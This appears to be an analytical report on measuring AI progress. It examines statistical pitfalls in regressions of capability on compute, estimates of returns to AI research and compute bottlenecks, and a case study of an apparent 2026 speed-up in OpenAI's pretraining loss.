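When the analyst wants to explain the ratio itself, such as research productivity (progress divided by research effort), Bartlett and Partnoy (2020), in *The Ratio Problem*, recommend testing whether the regression also needs 1 ÷ z and x ÷ z as variables. They tried this on a well-known finding that a firm's market value relative to its assets first rises and then falls as its managers own more of the shares. The pattern disappeared from their 15,672 observations when they added the extra terms. They also warn that errors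 in a ratio's denominator can bias the result, whereas errors in the numerator may only make it less precise. For capability per unit of compute, outsiders usually have to estimate the denominator.

### Time or compute on the horizontal axis

Researchers who study the cost of technologies have a similar problem. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. The rules suggest different policies, because subsidising production would make cost fall faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

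Sahal showed that the two rules become indistinguishable when production grows exponentially. Suppose that:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

cumulative production = A × e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(production ÷ A) ÷ g. Substituting this into the first gives:

cost = B × (production ÷ A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m ÷ g, although the derivation assumed that cost depends only on time. For example, if cost falls 10 per cent a year and cumulative production grows 30 per cent a year, each doubling of production will appear to cut cost by 24 per cent (own calculation), even if production has no effect on cost.

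Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each year, they fitted the rules to earlier years only and forecast the later ones. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good. Production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case, and the exponents they measured for Wright's law were close to Sahal's m ÷ g.

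They also tried a rule in which cost depends on both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor and inconsistent that they dropped it. When production follows a steady trend, a regression can attribute more of the change in cost to production and less to time, or the reverse, and fit the data almost as well.

Regressions of capability on compute and time can go wrong in the same way. The frontier has risen roughly linearly with time on Epoch AI's capability scale (ECI). If compute grows exponentially, capability also rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The table uses the earlier yearly figures of 14 ECI points and 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, and supposes that compute growth then halves to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year (own calculation).

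| Gain per year regardless of compute | Gain per OOM of compute | Total gain per year so far | Gain per year after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points | 14 points | 7 points |
| 7 points | 10 points | 14 points | 10.5 points |
| 14 points | 0 points | 14 points | 14 points |

All three rows fit the past equally well. If a forecast assumes that compute will keep growing at the same rate, it doesn't matter which row is right, and time is the more convenient axis because everyone knows the date. To answer a question about a cap or a chip shortage, the analyst needs to use compute as the axis and estimate the slope from something other than the shared trend. A record of good forecasts can't provide that slope, because forecasts based on either axis will be accurate as long as compute grows steadily.

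### Comparisons that separate compute from time

The simplest comparison is between models of one family. They are trained with the same methods, so better methods can't explain why the larger ones do better. An analyst can use it for the time horizon as well as for a capability index.

It assumes that the developer tuned models of every size equally well and didn't train the small models on the large one's answers. Such training would raise the small models' scores and make compute look less important. Applying the result to the whole industry also assumes that other training recipes gain as much from scale. This is a strong assumption, because the slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Meta families that Epoch AI used.

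Retraining old methods with today's compute would answer the question more directly, because it would show what developers could have achieved by scaling alone. The comparison is fair only if someone retunes the old methods for the larger scale. Old datasets can also be too small. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs 1.8 trillion tokens. OpenWebText, the imitation of GPT-2's training text that Patel and Han used, has about 9 billion, so the run would repeat it about 200 times (own calculation). A poor result could then reflect the repetition rather than the old training method.

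Comparing developers in the same year removes the gains they all made over time. The regression by Mertens and colleagues does this with release-period terms, and its developer terms remove any lasting advantage one company has over another. The slope on compute then comes from the remaining differences, such as those between a company's large and small models. Treating that slope as the effect of compute assumes that companies don't save their best methods for their largest models.

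Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance differences to compute. This share is less certain than the slope because it also depends on their estimate that frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period.

Comparing only the best models of a given year works poorly because their capabilities are too similar. Epoch AI found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 capability units of one another. At the average slope for the Meta families, tripling compute adds almost 0.2 units (own calculation), and even a "confident" compute estimate can be off by a factor of three. Estimation errors could therefore easily hide the real differences in compute. Including smaller models gives more variation, but the slope for small models may not hold at the frontier.

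A break in compute growth can help distinguish between the explanations in the table above, provided that whatever caused the break didn't also change methods. The period when capabilities improved for about a year without much growth in training compute is evidence against the explanation in the first row. But developers were adopting reasoning training at the time, so we can't tell from this period what ordinary methods would have achieved without more compute.

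Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is a better test of causation in one respect, because the company wasn't responding to a fall in revenue or a shortage of chips. However, its effect would be too small to be of much use. If the delay pushed back one frontier release by six weeks, and the frontier otherwise rose by 14 ECI points a year, the frontier would be 1.6 points lower in the meantime (own calculation). By comparison, the 90 per cent interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score alone covers almost 5 points.

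Although causes come before effects, adding a time lag can't show whether compute drives capability if compute grows at a constant rate. At 5× a year, for example, shifting the series by two years just divides every value by 25. On a logarithmic axis, this moves the whole line sideways. Its slope and fit stay the same for any lag, even one that puts capability before compute.

The lag between inputs and outputs helps test for a causal link when the growth rate changes. If training and release together take nine months, a slowdown in compute growth in January shouldn't affect released models before October. If capability growth slows in March, something else slowed it. Even a change that comes after the expected delay doesn't prove that compute caused it, because a developer that foresees a better method may buy the chips for it in advance.

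### Causes that rise along with compute

Developers that buy more compute also tend to hire more researchers, buy more data and do more reinforcement learning. If a regression leaves these out, the slope on compute includes part of their effect.

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. He also notes that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. Suppose that, in his chart, models with ten times the compute were released nine months later, and that better methods, data and staff add 4 points a year. Those improvements would add 3 points in nine months, leaving 9 of the 12 points for compute (own calculation).

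The bias matters for forecasting because the other causes don't always keep pace with compute. An older summary by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes forecasts of how often AI-written programs would pass their tests. Raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the pass rate from about 65 to 75 per cent, and the forecasts implied about 80 per cent for $1 billion. Record pass rates had already exceeded the forecasts, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

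Adding every other cause to the regression can make false findings more likely when the causes all rise together. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, regressing a random walk on five unrelated random walks instead of one raised the rate of false findings from 76 to 96 per cent. An analyst with ten yearly observations can't reliably separate the effect of compute from those of staff, data and reinforcement learning, and should instead use a comparison that holds some of them fixed.

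The analyst should also consider which of these causes depend on compute. Reinforcement learning takes compute, so if more chips let a developer do more of it, its benefits are part of the effect of having more chips. Holding reinforcement learning fixed would leave those benefits out. That makes sense when estimating the effect of pretraining compute alone, but not when estimating how much a chip shortage would slow progress.

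### Which models are in the sample, and how much compute they used

Analysts who want to study the frontier often keep only the highest-scoring models. This flattens the slope on compute, because a model trained with little compute gets into the sample only if its methods are unusually good, while one trained with a lot of compute can get in with ordinary methods.

Selecting models by score can greatly reduce the measured slope. Suppose each OOM of compute adds 10 points, and differences in compute and in everything else each contribute a standard deviation of 10 points to scores. The slope is 10 points per OOM among all models, but 2.9 among the top tenth by score (own calculation, assuming normal distributions). Selecting the top tenth by compute instead would leave the expected slope at 10, because it wouldn't favour small models with good methods.

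Missing data can also determine which models are included in a trend. Denain notes that his trends leave out many of the top-performing models, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. If the missing models did better than expected from their compute, as o1 apparently did, the chart understates how much methods have improved.

Even in a well-chosen sample, errors in compute estimates flatten the slope more when true compute varies less. Across nine years of growth at 0.7 OOMs a year, errors of the "confident" size shrink the slope by less than 3 per cent. Comparing yearly changes removes the long trend but leaves the errors. If true yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.15 OOMs, the slope between the changes falls to 12 per cent of its true value with "confident" estimates and to 3 per cent with "likely" ones (own calculation).

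Comparing yearly changes in compute and capability protects against false links, but it can easily hide real ones. If the changes seem unrelated, the compute estimates may be too inaccurate to show a link.

The same errors also shift credit from compute to methods. Suppose each OOM of compute actually adds 10 points and better methods add 3 points a year. If compute grows 0.7 OOMs a year, capability rises 10 points a year, 7 of them from compute. Now suppose the analyst compares models only within the same period and developer, where true compute has a standard deviation of just 0.5 OOMs. The errors in "confident" compute estimates would then reduce the estimated slope to about 7.5 points per OOM, and the analyst would credit compute with 5.2 points a year and methods with 4.8 (own calculation).

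A second, independent estimate of each model's compute can correct this. One estimate might come from counting operations and the other from the hardware and running time. Dividing the covariance of the scores with the first estimate by the covariance of the two estimates gives the slope without the flattening, because unrelated errors cancel out of both covariances on average. If both estimates rely on the same rumour about the model, their errors are related and the correction fails.

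### A sequence of checks

The checks below begin with those that need the least data.

| Check | Result that shows a failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replace compute with the date, then with an unrelated series that grew steadily | The fit is about as good | A shared trend |
| Compare yearly changes, if true compute growth varied by more than the errors in its estimates | The slope falls towards zero | A shared trend, or an effect that takes longer than a year |
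| Replace each ratio with its numerator and enter the denominator as a separate variable | The link mostly disappears | A shared denominator |
| Choose models by compute instead of by score | The slope becomes much steeper | Selection of high scorers |
| Keep only models with well-documented compute | The slope becomes much steeper | Errors in the compute estimates |
| Compare the slope across the industry with the slope within model families | The industry slope is much steeper | Better methods, data or staff that arrived along with the compute |
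| Fit the model to years of steady compute growth, then predict scores after the growth rate changed | The date alone predicts the scores at least as well | A slope on compute that came from the trend |

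## Measuring the returns to AI research when AI does some of the research

Better methods come from research, whose inputs are researchers' time, compute for experiments and, increasingly, the work of AI systems. The returns to research, r, are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of these inputs. If efficiency quadruples while inputs double, r is 2, because efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of inputs.

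### Research effort and how far the field has come

Most estimates of r rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology (here, algorithmic efficiency), I is the research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more research happens at once. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the field advances.

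If A and I both grow at steady rates, the left side is constant, so the right side must be too. This means λ times the growth rate of I must equal β times the growth rate of A, so r is λ ÷ β.

Forecasters care whether r is above 1 because that determines whether progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each gain in efficiency would let the same chips do proportionally more research, so I would rise in step with A, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). Suppose λ is 0.6 and efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and progress speeds up, with the tenth doubling taking 6.4 months. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and progress continues but slows, with the tenth doubling taking 31 months (own calculation).

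GovAI estimates r at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In its model, people still do some of the research, so r above 1 is not enough. AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't slow the rest. GovAI estimates the return to this automation at 3.45, again with a threshold of 1, but the interval is 0.60 to 8.22.

Dividing the growth rate of outputs by the growth rate of inputs gives r only once growth has settled into a steady pattern. By this method, a team of fixed size that is still making progress would have an infinite r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this division with statistical fits of Jones's equation. For the chess program Stockfish, efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew 23 per cent, so division gives 2.4. The fitted value was 0.825, with a standard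 error of 0.15. At that value, 23 per cent growth in testing would eventually sustain only about 19 per cent growth in efficiency (own calculation), so using the division meant treating a temporary burst of progress as permanent.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on research returns. It expresses economic growth as the number of researchers times research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. Across the industries, products and firms studied, research effort rose substantially and research productivity fell sharply. For example, keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

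For the US economy as a whole, they measure effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by a researcher's wage. If spending rises from $100 million to $300 million while the wage rises from $100,000 to $150,000, effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers. Valuing research at cost is a poor way to measure output, but it works here because it measures what companies put in. As a rough proxy for the wage, they use the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, though Erdil and colleagues note that a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015.

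Research productivity is growth divided by research effort. If growth is steady and effort rises 18-fold, productivity must fall to an eighteenth of its earlier level, whatever the reason. A chart of productivity falling as effort rises therefore doesn't show that effort became less effective, because it plots effort against its own reciprocal.

Growth stayed steady while research effort rose. An older theory of growth, with β at 0 and λ at 1, holds that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Under that theory, having 18 times as many researchers would have made chip density double about every six weeks instead of every two years (own calculation). That didn't happen, and Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every case they examined. They conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, which in Jones's equation means that β is above 0.

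Other explanations also fit these facts. Duplication could explain part of the pattern, since a low λ also makes extra researchers less useful. The count may also leave out the researchers responsible for the progress and include others instead. Bloom and colleagues looked for cases where they could match the research to the result, and dropped the falling price of light because they couldn't tell which of many kinds of research had contributed to it.

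A bigger doubt is whether the counted effort had any effect. Erdil and colleagues refitted the US data for 1948 to 2014, using total factor productivity (the Solow residual for the whole economy) as the output. They estimated r at about 0.25, but they couldn't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research input made no difference. Input and output had a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations were about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent ones. The estimate of r is usable if one already assumes that research drives productivity, but these data provide little evidence that it does.

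What counts as "harder" also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If chip density doubles every two years for forty years and the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors per chip at the end as at the beginning (own calculation). Percentages are still the right choice for r, because the feedback in the chip example above works through proportional gains.

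Falling research productivity doesn't imply that r is below 1, either. Over those forty years, density would double 20 times and the number of researchers would double about 4.2 times, giving an r of 4.8 (own calculation). That is several doublings of density for each doubling of research effort, even though ideas became much harder to find.

### Staff, compute or both

Measuring the returns to AI research starts with deciding which inputs to count. GovAI counts staff at the leading companies, and that count grew about 2.4× a year. Its model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, and GovAI says the model can't describe what happens if that compute runs short.

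Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The table uses that share for salaries and gives the rest to compute. It also assumes that research compute grows at the same rate as the world's AI chips, 3.3× a year. The efficiency rates are GovAI's baseline, the estimate for pretraining alone and Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress. The values of r are this report's own calculations.

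| Efficiency growth per year | r, staff only | r, staff and compute | r, compute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.07 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3× | 1.28 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 10× | 2.68 | 2.13 | 1.93 |

In the first row, adding compute to the inputs moves r from one side of 1 to the other. The difference between the rows is even larger. Innovations that depend on scale may also inflate all the efficiency rates.

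An analyst who has only total spending needs a price index, and Cunningham and colleagues say that no existing index fits, because compute gets cheaper while wages don't. Suppose a developer's research spending triples in a year, wages rise 10 per cent and a dollar buys 49 per cent more compute. Dividing spending growth by wage growth, as Bloom and colleagues do for the whole economy, gives input growth of 2.7×. Using an index that weights wages one third and compute two thirds gives 3.8×. If efficiency also tripled, r is 1.10 with the first method and 0.82 with the second (own calculation).

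Estimates of r also depend on how widely one counts research inputs. Erdil and colleagues point out that the input for chess programs could be the people working on the best ones or everyone researching game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a lower estimate of r.

### How far can researchers replace compute?

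If experiments need compute, adding many AI researchers without adding chips may achieve little. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company uses σ per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and extra thought can make up for missing experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits progress.

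In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for explosive progress when AI can fully replace human researchers but compute stays fixed. If labour and compute are substitutes, r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight in research must exceed 1. With a weight of one third, even the r of 2.13 in the table gives only 0.71 (own calculation). If labour and compute are complements, progress explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

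Researchers tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first regression relates compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices. It gives a σ of 2.58, because compute became much cheaper and the companies used far more of it per person.

The second regression assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models. Since those models grew faster than compute prices fell, each experiment became more expensive. The regression therefore also includes training compute, and it gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

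Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute is therefore on both sides of their second regression. The left side is a third of training compute divided by the number of employees, and the right side includes training compute as a control. If the number of employees were unrelated to prices and to training compute, the regression would give a σ of exactly zero (own calculation). Their near-zero estimate may show only that companies didn't hire in response to the price of compute.

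The assumption also fixes the number of full-sized experiments at one third per company per year, so the data can't show what happens when experiments become scarce. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could badly distort the second result. The first regression avoids having training compute on both sides, but it relies on the same invented series and on staff counts that include salespeople. Whitfill and Wu's results are compatible with almost any view about compute bottlenecks. Yearly figures for research compute, published separately from training compute, would help more than a better regression.

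### Do publications measure output or researchers?

Papers and patents seem to offer a long record of research output that doesn't depend on compute estimates. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. They explain the gap with a Cobb–Douglas function:

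output = A × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

In ten years, compute doubles five times and grows 32-fold. Since 32^0.2 is 2, this growth alone doubles output. Growth in the number of researchers would increase output further.

Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent of 0.2 from the share of value added that US research organisations don't pay to employees, so it doesn't depend on the publications they use to measure output. But it measures the effect of compute only if each input is paid what it adds to production. It also describes research organisations in general, which spend much less on compute than AI developers do.

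Benchmark scores doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, growing faster than publications. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that their series understates growth in AI compute because AI's share of all computing rose. If AI compute doubled every six months, an exponent of 0.2 would give a doubling time of 2.5 years. But an exponent of two thirds, which is closer to the spending of AI developers, would give three years with their original compute series (own calculation, ignoring growth in the number of researchers). Both versions fit the benchmark trend, so we can't use it to tell which exponent is right.

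A more basic problem with treating papers as output is that more researchers can write more papers without producing more useful ideas. If each researcher writes two papers, doubling the number of researchers from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the number of papers from 2,000 to 4,000. The elasticity of papers with respect to researchers is 1 in this example because the number of papers per researcher stays the same. Douglas and Verstyuk make a similar assumption when they justify using headcount on the grounds that scientists produce ideas at a roughly constant rate.

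Erdil and colleagues use publications to measure research input rather than output. For four areas of software research, they count the distinct authors who published on the subject. This is the better use of publications, because a paper is evidence that someone did research but not of how far it moved the field. Changes in publishing customs can still distort such measures. If AI tools help each person write more papers, the number of papers will grow faster than the number of people, and a count of authors may miss the AI's work altogether.

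Patents have a similar problem, since changes in the law alter how many people file, and economists use patents to measure both input and output. Douglas and Verstyuk's own index of benchmark results avoids counting papers, but it gives more weight to benchmarks with more contributions and rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks. It therefore still depends partly on how many people work in the field.

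Estimating returns to research requires a good output measure as well as a good input series. For programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems, Erdil and colleagues relied on a finding that better software had mattered at least as much as better hardware, so they gave software the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. Their r of 3.5 for this area, the highest of the four, therefore compares the number of authors with a growth rate taken from computer chips.

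### When AI labour is both input and output

AI systems now do some of the research, so counting only staff understates the input and makes research look more productive than it was. If AI assistance had doubled the useful work of GovAI's researchers over two years, total labour would have grown 3.3× a year instead of 2.4×, and r would fall from 1.07 to 0.76 (own calculation).

An analyst could use a capability score to estimate AI labour, since better models do more useful work. Cunningham and colleagues provide a possible conversion rate. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each additional ECI point has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. This estimate isn't circular, because the data on the speed-up come from engineers rather than from the index. But it leads to a circular comparison if an analyst uses the 9 per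 cent to calculate how much AI labour a developer had, and then compares that labour with gains in the same index.

Suppose staff and compute stay fixed and AI labour is the only research input that grows. Analysts infer efficiency from capability, and at 9.2 ECI points per order of magnitude of compute, each point implies 28 per cent more efficiency. Under the conversion rate from capability to AI labour, each point also implies 9 per cent more research input. The ratio of the two growth rates, r, is therefore 2.9 whether the index rises by one point or by thirty (own calculation). This figure depends only on the two conversion rates, so it isn't evidence that research has high returns, though an analyst would report it that way. If a developer had raised its score by practising on the benchmarks, measured input and output would both rise and r would still be 2.9.

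When staff numbers also grow, the ratio between inputs and outputs is no longer fixed, but the capability score still raises both. Valuing AI labour at the price of its tokens avoids using the score, but the analyst then needs a price index that adjusts for better models, and an index based on benchmarks would depend on the score again. The inference compute that developers use for research would at least be a physical quantity, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it.

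Forecasting models can assume that AI capability speeds up research without measuring the effect. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that the same compute achieves ten times as much research once AI surpasses human scientists as it did when AI first automated machine-learning engineering. In that model, the second half of that progress takes about 3 of the 18 months. This acceleration follows from assumed values, which Gan describes as illustrative, so it isn't evidence that capability speeds up research.

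A better way to value AI labour is by the human time it saves. A developer could assign research tasks at random to people with last year's model or this year's, judge the results without knowing which model each person used, and compare the hours they needed. If people with the newer model took 60 hours where the others took 100, an hour with the newer model would produce as much as 1.67 hours with the older one (own calculation). This ratio is calculated without the capability index, so an analyst can compare the two.

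### From capability back to capability

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capability, measured in ECI points, provides more research labour; more labour increases total research effort; and more effort raises the ECI. The loop starts and ends with the same index, so labour and effort need their own measures.

| Stage | Change to make | Result to measure |
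|---|---|---|
| Capability to labour | Give researchers a newer model | Human hours saved on the same research tasks |
| Labour to effort | Add labour to one team, and both labour and experimental compute to another | Efficiency gains that each team finds |
| Effort to capability | Increase labour and experimental compute together | Rise in the ECI with training compute held fixed |

Writing after METR published an assessment of Anthropic, Davidson revised his view of each stage by a different amount. He changed his view of the first stage most, because a moderate rise in the ECI had brought a large rise in research labour. The size of this effect may depend on which skills improved.

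On the second stage, Davidson argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting a compute bottleneck. This is evidence against the view that labour is nearly useless without more compute, and so against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. It doesn't rule out a later bottleneck, once AI labour has grown much more than the supply of experiments.

He made only a small change to the third stage. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which suggests the same effort was producing more progress than before. But the less someone believes AI labour caused the speed-up, the more of it they have to attribute to higher returns on effort. A single observation of faster progress isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. If progress doubled, either labour or returns might have doubled while the other stayed the same. An analyst who infers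 both doublings from the same speed-up would expect progress to have quadrupled.

A high return may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that can improve only some of the methods used in training. Suppose two processes each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8×. A second tenfold improvement to the same process reduces it only to 50.5, a further gain of 1.09× (own calculation). A test run during the first improvement would overstate the strength of the loop during the second.

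Cunningham and colleagues tentatively calculate that progress would sustain itself if each ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate the increase at 9 per cent, and say this figure has been rising. The threshold depends on r. If one more point requires 28 per cent more efficiency, achieving that gain takes 26 per cent more research effort when r is 1.07, but only 10 per cent more when r is 2.68 (own calculation). The estimated 9 per cent is far below the first threshold and just below the second.

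## Explaining a sudden speed-up in outputs

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5. The loss had fallen slowly for years, then began to fall several times as fast in early 2026. More training compute, better methods and AI help with the research could each explain the change. Some of the change may come from how OpenAI measured the loss.

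### OpenAI's loss series

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 stayed slightly above 0.90, GPT-4.5 reached 0.876, and OpenAI has since achieved a loss below 0.8. The article also reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

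Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, working for METR, plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second, which starts in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. At the second rate, losses fall by about 0.12 in nine months, which would take more than five years at the first rate (own calculation).

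The first line fits the early years poorly. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then, apart from GPT-4.5, barely changed until GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5. So in April 2026, two months after the bend, OpenAI had only returned to about the loss it reached in February 2025.

### Finding a bend and testing it

Analysts usually look for a bend by trying many dates. For each date, they fit one line up to it and a second line that starts where the first ends. They then choose the date with the smallest total squared error. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone isn't evidence of a bend.

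In one of its tests for accelerations, Epoch AI uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. A bend in the trend adds two parameters, the second slope and the date of the change. With 13 models, adding the bend has to reduce the squared error by about a third to improve the BIC (own calculation). A sevenfold change in slope probably meets that threshold easily.

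Searching for the date also makes false findings more likely. An analyst who tested ten unrelated dates at the 5 per cent level would find at least one false bend 40 per cent of the time (own calculation). Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the real risk is smaller, but still above 5 per cent.

Two joined lines also can't represent a sudden jump. Suppose a developer's loss is 0.90 until February, and the models it releases three, six and nine months later all have a loss of 0.80. The line that starts at 0.90 in February and best fits those three models falls by 0.17 a year (own calculation). That is slightly steeper than METR's second line, although the developer improved only once.

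### Rival explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| More training compute | Plotted against compute, the new models continue the old trend |
| Better methods | The new models have a lower loss than old methods reach with the same compute |
| Delayed improvements released together | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog |
| AI help with research | Researchers find improvements faster than before, and faster still as the AI gets better |
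| A small held-out dataset | The bend shrinks or disappears on other text |
| A change of tokenizer | Loss drops in one step, and loss per character doesn't |
| The placing of the break | Moving the date or dropping a model changes the result a lot |

Several of these explanations can be true together. For example, AI help lowers the loss mainly by helping researchers find better methods, so AI help and better methods can both explain the same speed-up. A backlog can include both methods that OpenAI hadn't used and chips that it hadn't yet put into a large training run.

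### Could the measurement explain it?

OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. The change came too early to cause a bend in 2026, but it could exaggerate one. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, loss per token rises by about 5 per cent, which hides some of the early progress. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio between the slopes from seven to roughly four (own calculation).

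A second new tokenizer in 2026 could have lowered the loss without improving the model's predictions. To account for the whole fall from 0.90 to 0.76, it would have to split the code into 18 per cent more tokens (own calculation). OpenAI could rule this out by publishing the loss per character.

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small, but random error is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average difference is 0.03, and a fall of 0.12 is almost four times that (own calculation). Tokens from the same file aren't independent, so the same precision would require more than 1,000 tokens, but not an enormous number.

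Bias is a more serious possibility. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that the training of recent models focuses more on code. Ivanov checked for this kind of problem in the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models, using web text, code and miscellaneous data that were all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly affected his results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models or use code from OpenAI's codebase.

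The flat part of the curve may also contain less evidence than it seems to. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, possibly because OpenAI built all three on the same base model or on closely related ones. If so, the fit counts one pretraining run as three separate signs of slow progress.

### Did OpenAI catch up after two years?

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that mostly familiar facts explain the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having fixed its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply all the methods its researchers had found in the meantime and use chips it already had for larger runs. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was time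 for more than one before GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If OpenAI made two years of delayed progress plus nine months of normal progress in nine months, the fall of 0.12 in loss represents 33 months of progress, or about 0.043 a year. Loss fell 0.039 a year (own calculation) between GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, and GPT-4.5, the one earlier model for which OpenAI clearly did scale up pretraining. The two rates are close, so delayed progress could explain the fall without research having become faster.

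Ordinary progress could also have produced large efficiency gains that developers had not yet fully used. If pretraining efficiency improved 3× a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then by the time of GPT-5.2 a model could have matched GPT-4's loss with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Going from that smaller run back to GPT-4's compute would have raised effective compute 20-fold (own calculation), without a new method or a record-sized run.

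This is a better starting point than a sevenfold acceleration of research, but it relies on Brockman's remark and outsiders' reports about OpenAI's training runs, which are not measurements of compute. gw's explanation can still be tested. Over the next six months, loss will drop by 0.02 if the fall slows to about 0.04 a year, or by 0.08 if METR's second line continues (own calculation).

### The missing compute figures

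OpenAI published dates and losses but not the compute used to train each model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the data and asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Suppose the loss can never go below 0.40, and its distance from that floor shrinks as effective compute to the power of −0.1. If loss falls from 0.90 to 0.78, the distance shrinks from 0.50 to 0.38. Effective compute has then grown by (0.50 ÷ 0.38)^10, or 15.6×. The loss curve can't show how OpenAI achieved that (own calculation):

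| Growth of physical compute | Growth of efficiency | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6× | 1× | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 4× | 3.9× | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 1× | 15.6× | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In the first row, OpenAI learned nothing new, and any competitor with enough chips could do the same. In the last row, a cap on training compute would have had no effect. The total increase in effective compute is also uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor. The same fall would require only a 4.2× increase with a floor of zero, but 165× with a floor of 0.60 (own calculation).

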